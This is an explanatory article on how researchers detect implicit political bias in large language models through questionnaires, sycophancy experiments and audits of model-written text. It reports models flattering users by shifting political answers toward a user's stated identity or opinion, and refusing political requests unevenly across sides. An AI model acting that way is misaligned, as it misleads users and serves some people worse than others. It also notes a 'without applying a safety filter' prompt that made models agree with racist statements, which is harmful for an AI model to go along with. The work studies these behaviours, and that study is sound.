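# Implicit political bias in large language models: how it is detected and whether it differs across languages

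## What is implicit political bias in a language model?

Implicit political bias in a large language model is a systematic political leaning that appears in the model's behaviour or internal workings without being stated as an opinion. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look up candidates, summarise the news and draft arguments, so a leaning in the output can reach readers who never asked for political views.

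*The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a small example of implicit political bias from 2023. It describes asking ChatGPT two questions separately: "Is President Biden a good president?" and "Was President Trump a good president?" Both answers began by professing neutrality, but only the one about Biden went on to list several "notable accomplishments". Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports a blunter example from the same year. When asked for a poem admiring Donald Trump, ChatGPT replied that it had no "personal opinions or political bias", but when asked for one admiring Joe Biden, it wrote verses about "a leader with a heart of gold".

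Two pairs of answers are not enough to show bias. Even the two Brookings questions differ a little, because Biden was in office and Trump was not. ChatGPT also produces different text when someone repeats a request, and its behaviour changes over time. In the Brookings tests, it refused to write a poem about Trump in mid-April but agreed to in early May. The same imbalance across many comparable pairs of politicians would count as bias.

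An *explicit lean* is the political position a model gives when asked directly for its opinion. An *implicit lean* is a systematic political tilt in the model's behaviour or internals that it does not state as an opinion. In the Brookings exchange, the model showed little or no explicit lean, and the relevant part is what it said after the disclaimer.

### Where a lean can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages, beginning with pretraining. They gather a very large corpus of text and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text it receives but has no settled way of answering questions. According to Brookings, the training mix for GPT-3, a 2020 model from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, was weighted 60% to pages from a crawl of the internet, 22% to curated web content, 16% to books and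 3% to Wikipedia.

A model can pick up a political lean from such a mix without anyone intending it. If the corpus contains more favourable text about one politician than about another, the model becomes more likely to produce favourable text after the first politician's name. The lean may also differ between languages, since French text comes from different newspapers, forums and parliaments than English text does. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) suggest in *The Hidden Bias* that an existing lean could reinforce itself, because models' output ends up on the web, where developers collect the next corpus.

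Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, called the *instruction-tuned model*. The developer trains it on sample answers and on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people grade or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Their preferences can reflect their politics. In a podcast remark quoted by Brookings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bias that made him most nervous was that of the raters. Löhr and colleagues suggest that this stage may produce a model that sounds neutral but still reflects the raters' worldview. This hypothesis needs its own evidence.

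Training a model on a preference that isn't political can also give it a political bias. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had written no rule against discussing Trump and that its staff couldn't explain why ChatGPT refused to. Semafor guessed that graders had marked down incendiary answers of every kind, that a lot of web text about Trump is incendiary, and that the model had learned in training to associate Trump with incendiary content.

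Moderation, which blocks or restricts answers, also introduces political bias when it is applied unevenly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods. Developers can train the model to refuse, give it standing instructions to avoid subjective political questions (as Anthropic has done), or filter its inputs and outputs using fixed lists or classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. If a chatbot refuses to write jokes about one party but writes them about the other, it looks partisan when its responses are compared, even though each refusal looks careful on its own.

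These stages overlap. A trained refusal comes from post-training, but to the user it looks just like a filter. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, points out that commercial chatbots supplement the model with system-level instructions, tools for finding information and, in ChatGPT's case, a memory of the user's earlier conversations. A researcher who queries the model through code usually bypasses these additions and may get different answers from the ones a voter sees in the app.

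### A tilt relative to what?

Political bias, in a model as in a newspaper, is a systematic tilt towards some positions, parties or people. Researchers draw its boundary in different places. Löhr and colleagues look at whether a model agrees or disagrees with political propositions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) casts a wider net and scores five kinds of behaviour:

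- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- declining a political question without a valid reason

A model's political lean is explicit only when it presents opinions as its own. The other behaviours can bias a conversation even when every fact in it is correct.

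Bias can only be judged against a neutral position, though, and that position differs between countries. In March 2024, for example, the French parliament voted 780 to 72 to write a guaranteed freedom to have an abortion into the constitution, and Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally voted in favour. In the United States, the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and the issue still divides Democrats from Republicans. So when a model calls abortion a woman's right, its answer matches a broad consensus in France but only one party's position in the United States.

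The political centre depends on the exact question as well as the country, so we can't conclude that France is simply further left than the United States. French law allows abortion on request up to fourteen weeks of pregnancy. This is close to the fifteen-week limit (counted slightly differently) in the Mississippi law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2022, which American progressives fought as a severe restriction.

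Some researchers accept this and use the centre of one country's politics as their reference point. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how, before Sweden's 2026 election, a team sorted model-written texts on 107 issues into positive, negative and neutral, then compared them with the parties' campaign positions. OpenAI instead looks for equal treatment of two sides. It writes five versions of each question, from charged liberal to charged conservative, and judges all the answers by the same standard, though it draws many of its topics from American party platforms. Public opinion can also be the reference point. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' leanings with opinion polls.

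These standards can give different results for the same text. If four in five voters back a measure, an article that gives each side half the space treats the sides equally but misrepresents public opinion. Giving supporters four fifths of the space would reflect public opinion, but the sides would no longer get equal treatment.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* observes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. Moderate views are still a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, since doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.

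The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that nobody can achieve all three at once. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025). The distinction matters for chatbots because a model's texts may push readers in one political direction even if its developer intends no political bias and follows an even-handed procedure.

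This does not mean that all models are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and a researcher can measure a model's distance from a stated reference point without believing that the point is neutral. A harder objection is that a difference in tone may reflect the facts. If one politician passed fewer laws or broke more promises than another, describing both in the same tone would distort the record, and Fisher and colleagues also warn against giving weak and strong claims equal standing. A difference in tone is therefore evidence of bias only to the extent that the two cases are comparable.

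### Left and right, libertarian and authoritarian

Many studies describe a model's political bias using two axes. The economic axis runs from left (higher taxes, redistribution, public services) to right (private enterprise, a smaller state). The social axis runs from libertarian (prioritizing individual freedom in matters such as drugs, sexuality and speech) to authoritarian (prioritizing order, tradition and obedience). Somebody who wants low taxes and legal cannabis is right-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one, a combination that a single left-right scale can't show. These two axes have become close to standard in research on language models because of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that uses them.

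The axes suit some disputes better than others. Socialist and centre-right legislators both voted for France's 2004 ban on conspicuous religious symbols in state schools, so a model's position on headscarves in those schools reveals little about whether it leans left or right.

### What "implicit" refers to

"Implicit" most often describes a political tilt that appears in a model's behaviour but not in its stated positions. The Biden and Trump answers are one example. Another would be a model that disclaims any party preference but rates a CV lower when a conservative student club is added to it. Researchers can find evidence of this tilt in a model's emphasis, tone, omissions and choices, without access to its internals.

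Löhr and colleagues use "implicit" differently. They give a model political propositions in English and tell it to answer as, for example, a "German speaking person". They call any shift from the model's usual answers an explicit stereotype. They then give it the propositions in German without naming a persona, and call the resulting shift an implicit stereotype. "Implicit" here describes the cue, not the answers, since the model openly agrees or disagrees with each proposition.

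Whether a shift of that kind is a fault again depends on the reference point. Fisher and colleagues write one ideal, *uniform neutrality*, as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the system M should give nearly the same answer to a request x whether it comes with background information K or L. Under another of their ideals, *reflective neutrality*, the system's leanings should match each user's own. If the language of a question counts as background information, a model that moves towards opinion in France when asked in French violates uniform neutrality. It also comes closer to reflective neutrality for users who share that opinion. But the prompt language is a poor guide to whose opinion a user shares, since French is also the language of Quebec and much of West Africa.

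Researchers also call political structure inside a model implicit when the model's answers don't show it. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, explains that researchers can measure associations by how similar these lists are, or by how likely words are to occur together. For example, the lists might separate Republican senators from Democratic ones even though the model treats both alike in its answers. A model has to tell the parties apart to answer ordinary factual questions about Congress, so this separation alone isn't a political lean. It would become one if the lists for one party's senators were systematically closer to the lists for words of praise.

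### A term from psychology

The distinction between explicit and implicit attitudes comes from social psychology. *Extending the Implicit Association Test (IAT)* quotes Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji's 1995 definition of implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that shape how people feel and act towards others. In 1998 Greenwald and others introduced the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how fast people sort words into categories.

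Psychologists still disagree about what "implicit" means. Some use it only to mean that a researcher measured something indirectly, while others mean that the process is automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend the first meaning in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. One reason to prefer it is that people can often predict their own scores, as *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* notes, which would be surprising if they were unaware of the attitudes being measured. Psychologists also dispute the test's zero point, the score that is supposed to mean "no preference", so they too lack an agreed reference point.

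In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction between explicit and implicit bias to language models, looking at stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They say they do not mean to anthropomorphize the models or speculate about mechanisms. According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), they have also cautioned against comparing model scores directly with human ones. The human test measures how quickly people press keys, whereas theirs measures which words a model pairs.

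*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that alignment training, the part of post-training that steers a model towards human values, teaches the model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association intact. This may be right, but it is a claim about what happens inside the model, which an indirect measurement of behaviour can't establish alone.

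The analogy is weakest when people and models describe their own views. A person who claims to have no preference between two parties is reporting on herself, perhaps wrongly, but a chatbot may say it has no political opinions only because of post-training or a standing instruction, and the statement need not report on anything. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) argue that even in people, implicit bias may come from learning which things often appear together and need not express a hidden personal attitude. Applied to politics, this would mean that a model learns which names often appear near praise or blame in its training text.

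## Why are direct political questions not enough?

The most common way to test a model for political lean is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The model has to agree or disagree with political statements, so this measures its explicit lean. The results are easy to plot on a chart, but researchers disagree about how much can be learned about the model from them.

### How a model takes a political test

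The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. To test a model, researchers usually put each statement in a prompt with the four options, tell the model to pick one, and enter its choices on the test's website. The website returns a score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on the economic axis and another from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian) on the social axis.

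The test's makers do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working out how much each answer moved the scores. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one, about monopolies, towards neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 for a social one. A few answers can therefore shift a model noticeably to the left or right.

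Voting advice questionnaires compare a respondent's answers with those of parties or candidates. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) applies one of them, Switzerland's Smartvote, to 66 models. One version of its agreement score is 100 minus the difference between two answers, each on a scale from 0 to 100, so a model that answers 75 and a politician who answers 25 agree by 50%. The main version squares the differences, which penalises extreme disagreements more and may slightly favour centrist parties, whose members give moderate answers.

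Models usually score left of centre and socially libertarian on direct political questions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) placed 96.3% of the models they tested in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. The models were available in late 2025 and came from American, Chinese and European developers. National questionnaires give similar results. According to *Researchers*, a 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, a team gave chatbots the statements from Danish candidate tests, and all the chatbots landed at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

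### Wording and forced choice

Most of these tests only work if the researcher forces the model to choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 earlier papers using the Political Compass Test had forced a choice. In January 2024 they gave ten models the statements and options without telling them to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer, and even the model that answered most often gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements.

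Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. But 63 answers went on to argue both sides, and 22 argued only one, so at least 17 disclaimed any opinion and then made a one-sided case. An implicit lean would show up in these one-sided answers, but the test can't score them.

When Röttger and colleagues forced the models to choose an answer, small changes in wording shifted the scores considerably. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each statement instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. But both models in this experiment stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of the lean was much more stable than its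 size.

The two models' answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues asked them for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and a small Mistral model did the same on 23.

These models are now long out of date, but the criticism changed how researchers measure political lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) objected that the Political Compass Test has little documentation of how its statements were developed and tested, and that some of them are loaded or irrelevant (one is about astrology). They added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They used three versions of each statement: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expresses the opposite political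 view. They asked about each version in ten ways, which gave 30 prompts per statement. Nine of the ten ways let the model answer in its own words, and a classifier then labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

Their measure starts from the difference between agreement and disagreement, calculated separately for left-wing and right-wing statements:

Bias(left) = share of answers agreeing with left-wing statements − share disagreeing

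Total bias = (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias on those statements is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its bias on those is −0.3, and the total is −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would score 1 on both sides and 0 overall, so a general tendency to agree doesn't count as a political lean.

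Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses from 11 models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. No model was clearly on the right, and the instruction-tuned ones were mostly on the left, but the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some, especially GPT-3.5. This exaggeration is partly due to how the statements are worded. GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work "should not expect society's support", a right-wing answer, and that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, a left-wing one.

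With the new measure, Faulborn and colleagues dropped about a third of the responses because the classifier's confidence was too low. If balanced answers were more likely to be dropped, the remaining responses would make the models look more partisan than they are.

### Who the model takes to be asking

Language models are often *sycophantic*, meaning they adapt their answers to the user's apparent views. Post-training probably encourages this, because human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. A model's answers to a questionnaire could therefore reflect its reaction to the person asking as well as its usual position.

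Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this in April 2026 on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Because they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions, they could calculate which party each model's answers were closer to. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

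All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the asker. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the survey questions and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 most divisive survey questions, along with the two other tests, and changed only the asker's stated identity. One version of the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another presented the asker as a progressive Democrat. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

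| Stated identity of the asker | Survey questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often the models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative identity shifted the models' answers much more than the progressive one did. It lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive identity raised that share by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure, the distance between the model's answers and each party's, the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved right but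 stayed left of it.

This imbalance arises partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by only 25 points. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that a standard test prompt already works much like a question from a progressive. The models' guesses about which answer the asker wanted fit this idea, as do their descriptions of the asker. Of these descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

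This part of the argument is less well supported than the shifts themselves. A model that leans left for some other reason might also guess that the asker wants a left-leaning answer. And when the models rated the imagined asker from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost in the middle.

Törnberg and Schimmel also told the models that the asker was a retiree, an ordinary American or a student doing civics homework. None of these descriptions moved the answers by more than 0.04 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the lean came mainly from the assumption that a researcher was asking, describing the asker as a retiree should have reduced it more. The models seem to lean left for a range of ordinary askers, but askers can reverse that lean with one sentence saying they are conservative.

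A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But they found the same imbalance, though smaller, when the asker only claimed to work for a conservative or a progressive think tank.

Users also reveal their politics by arguing for a position, which can affect a model's response differently from naming a political identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) separated the two effects. The researchers gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for a comment of up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, some included a personal opinion with no clue to the user's identity, and others contained both or neither. Three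 language models then graded each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

A description of the user alone moved all 13 models towards the politics of that type of person, and a stated opinion alone moved most of them towards the user's view. But the models that reacted most to one tended to react least to the other (rank correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments were 10.3 points further right after a right-wing opinion than after a left-wing one, but the gap between right-wing and left-wing identities was only 4.6 points. Kimi K2.5 had a 15.8-point gap for identity but moved away from stated opinions, with comments 5.2 points further left after a right-wing opinion than after a left-wing one. When a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

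An audit that varies only the asker's identity would therefore rate Llama 3.3 70B as fairly steady and miss how far it shifts toward the views of a user who argues for them. The experiment also shows that models adapt to the user in free text, so the multiple-choice format isn't the cause. The size of the effects is less certain, because the judge models' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). The prompts also stated that the model was writing for the user they described, which may encourage more tailoring than a passing remark would.

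### Conviction or default

Even if the wording and the asker stay the same, a forced choice doesn't show why the model chose its answer. A model gives each option a probability before it answers. One model might give "agree" 51% and another 99%. Both answers would usually be recorded as "agree", but a trivial change to the prompt could flip the first. Debevc and colleagues therefore calculated scores from the probabilities themselves for eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of wording, language, option order and other features.

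A model may have answering habits unrelated to politics, such as favouring whichever option comes first. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option, regardless of the statement, would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. They cancel out this effect by reversing the order of the options and averaging the results.

A habit of agreeing or disagreeing is harder to remove, because the test is unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel found that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to only 20. A model that agreed with everything would look right-wing, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the usual left-wing result. A habit of disagreeing might explain some of it, particularly on the social axis. In the free-text experiment by Röttger and colleagues, every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, and most of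 the reversals on social questions made the model look more libertarian.

One of the prompts that Debevc and colleagues tried told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this prompt moved the social score towards authoritarian by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. The models were probably just agreeing with whatever statement they received, rather than revealing a hidden authoritarian bias. The statements that gained the most agreement included ones about racial superiority and one-party states, but also the claim that astrology accurately explains many things.

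Researchers can check for this by asking each question in two opposite versions, as Faulborn and colleagues did with their reversed statements. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for disputes between the United States and China and reports two numbers for each model. *Net bias* is the position that remains after combining the two versions, and *swing* is the model's tendency to agree with either version. A model that endorses both a claim and its opposite has a large swing and little or no net bias.

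Scores near the centre are just as hard to interpret. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, the smallest Gemma model scored close to zero on both axes, but only because it gave left-wing and right-wing answers equally often, as it would if it answered at random. The largest Gemma model gave the left-wing answer to 71% of the economic statements. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder, with its use of the "strongly" options falling from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers were still left-wing.

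### What the rankings are good for

Supporters of questionnaires reply that the tests still allow consistent comparisons between models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a practical way to compare many models, though it accepts that a fixed set of answers can't capture everything a model might say about politics.

Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models three political questionnaires, introduced in ten different wordings. Differences between the models accounted for 90–98% of the variation in the scores they analysed, and the wording for less than 2%. Models that scored further left on economics in one questionnaire also tended to do so in the others, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 across a larger group of models.

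This is compatible with the large shifts that Röttger and colleagues found. If models are far enough apart, a new wording can move each of them noticeably without changing their order. But Sakhawat and colleagues always used forced choice and didn't vary who was asking, and a different asker can change the order. In Törnberg and Schimmel's default test, GPT-4o was slightly to the right of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Political Compass. With a conservative asker, it was well to the left of both.

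The ranking of models also depends on the questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues found only moderate agreement between rankings from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, which put roughly 80–85% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones). *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares Smartvote with Swiss referendums and reports that the strength of the lean can change even more between instruments than the ranking does.

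The label "libertarian" can also mislead. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' social scores on the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.03) with their authority scores on another test, SapplyValues, but a strong correlation (0.72) with their scores on that test's conservative-to-progressive scale. A model in the libertarian-left quadrant is therefore probably progressive on cultural questions, but it may or may not object to a powerful state.

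Rankings are therefore useful for comparing models, or successive versions of one model, under identical conditions, and for choosing which ones to examine more closely. They are more convincing alongside other evidence. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, combines questionnaires with three measures of the text that models write, and all four point in a consistent direction.

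However, a questionnaire score is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular task. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to label the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors, though a test of only 26 models could have missed a modest relationship. Similarly, in the Danish results, the chatbots' own answers put them near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but when the University of Copenhagen team asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the chatbots instead favoured the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance.

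## How is bias measured in the texts a model writes?

Researchers also look for political lean in the texts a model writes, because its questionnaire answers poorly predict what it will write. These texts are also closer to ordinary use, since people ask chatbots to draft an essay, polish a speech or explain who a politician is, and few ask whether the chatbot agrees with a political statement.

Most of these audits follow the same steps. Researchers choose a set of issues or public figures, write requests that resemble what real users ask for, and collect many texts, since any single one could be unrepresentative. They then classify each text, often by its *stance*, meaning whether it is for, against or neutral on the issue. Finally, they compare the results with a reference point, such as the views of a party's voters or the text that the same model writes for the other side. Because there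 can be hundreds of thousands of texts, the classifying is usually done by another language model, called a *judge model*, which may have a political lean of its own.

### Hundreds of issues, thousands of requests

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) took both their issues and their requests from real conversations. They used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 English messages on political topics from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. From groups of similar messages they drew 212 issues, including AI regulation, the legalisation of marijuana and the Yugoslav Wars.

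About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the topic with a blank and removing anything that pushed the text in one direction. They kept the rest, including spelling mistakes, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts, of which the experiments used 636,000.

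The judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each text into one of six categories: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, eight in November 2024 and two, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini, in July 2025. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts about the neutral version fell into the same category. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was positive on 67, negative on 44 and neutral on 69.

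Not all of these defaults are political bias. The list includes 25 issues, such as murder, domestic violence and white supremacy, on which hardly anyone would want a balanced essay. But even if GPT-4o-mini's texts were one-sided on all 25, they were also usually one-sided on 86 other issues. Some of these are uncontroversial, like helping the homeless, while others divide American voters. Its texts about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions were among the most consistently positive, while those about the ethics of abortion were almost always neutral.

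Users can override a model's default by asking for a particular side, though not always completely. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote positive texts for 167 of the 212 prompts that asked for them, and negative texts for 197 of the prompts that asked for those. But it also regularly included a point for the other side in response to 77 of the positive prompts and 86 of the negative ones. Across all ten models, the more often a model wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones when asked to (correlation −0.58). A user arguing against a model's default is therefore more likely to get a hedged essay than a user arguing for it.

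To see whether these defaults favoured a party, Röttger and colleagues turned to iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote yes or no on political issues. Twenty of its issues matched theirs. They gave models and voters a score on the same scale:

Net stance = share in favour − share against

The score runs from −1 to +1. Democrats on the website were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models mostly wrote against it (about −0.5). The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans.

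This comparison makes models look slightly closer to whichever party is more divided on an issue. A voter on the website has to answer yes or no, but a model can write a neutral text, which pulls its score towards zero. On the death penalty, a model that wrote only balanced essays would have scored almost the same as the Democrats. Neutral texts can't explain the whole result, though, because on 8 of the 20 issues the models scored further from zero than the voters of either party. A bigger limitation is that twenty issues and self-selected volunteers may not represent American politics.

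The ten models had very similar defaults. They differed most on China's internet restrictions and its political system. The Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, were often neutral about the restrictions and positive about the political system, while the others tended to be more negative about both. Lim and Röttger's *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* has since adapted the method to compare prompts in English and Chinese.

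### The same method in a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used IssueBench's templates to test newer models before Sweden's election in September 2026. Its 107 issues came from three Swedish voting advice questionnaires and included an aviation tax and a third legal gender. Combining each issue with 77 writing tasks and the same three kinds of framing, all in Swedish, gave 24,717 prompts per model. The six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, wrote 148,302 texts in total.

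Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and ChatGPT's model wrote neutral texts more often than the rest. Grok differed most, particularly on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has said he wants it to be closer to his own views. Johansson also said that more of those values appear in Grok's texts. That would explain the difference, but an audit of finished texts can't show how it arose.

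Chalmers' press release places five of the six models in the middle of Swedish politics. In the paper, all six, including Grok, are closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. But after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The data therefore don't show that any model prefers a party, although a small preference could still exist.

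A middle position on a left–right scale can also be an average of one-sided positions on different issues. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model might look neutral on such a scale while writing pro-environmental texts about climate and tough-on-crime texts about gangs. Voters who care mainly about one of these issues would still get one-sided help.

The Swedish result looks milder than the American one, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The Swedish study tested newer models and measured bias relative to Swedish politics, which has a different centre from American politics.

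### What a text says and how it says it

Stance is only one part of a text's politics. The subtitle of *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names two parts, "What is said and how it is said". For example, two essays can both support longer prison sentences, one by describing the victims of crime and the other by defending the authority of the state. A stance classifier would give them the same label, but they appeal to different readers and may differ in how many they persuade.

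A *paired request* can detect some of these differences. The researcher asks a model for the same kind of help on behalf of two opposing sides, then compares the two answers. Each request is for one side only, so an answer is not biased just because it is one-sided, but the help should be equally good for both sides.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses three things:

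- even-handedness, or whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence
- opposing perspectives, or whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments
- refusals, or whether the model declines to help

An invented example shows how the criteria work. Suppose one user asks for a short persuasive essay in favour of lowering the voting age to 16, and another asks for one against it. The model writes both, as follows:

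| Criterion | Essay for votes at 16 | Essay against votes at 16 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Three full paragraphs, each with an example from a country that made the change | Three bullet points and no examples | Not even-handed |
| Opposing perspectives | One sentence near the end admits that turnout might be low | The first and last sentences tell the reader that many experts disagree | Present in both |
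| Refusals | None | None | None |

A stance classifier would not detect a problem here, because the first essay is mostly for the change and the second mostly against it, as the users wanted. The refusal rate would also be zero. The second criterion records that both essays mention the other side, but not that one does so much more prominently. Only the first criterion shows that the model helped one user better than the other.

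One such pair would prove little, so Anthropic reports the share of pairs that are even-handed. That share doesn't show which side got the better help, so a low score could come from a left-wing lean, a right-wing lean or inconsistency.

### Developers grading their own models

In Anthropic's test, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Refusals were rare. Llama 4 refused most often (9%), and Grok 4 almost never did.

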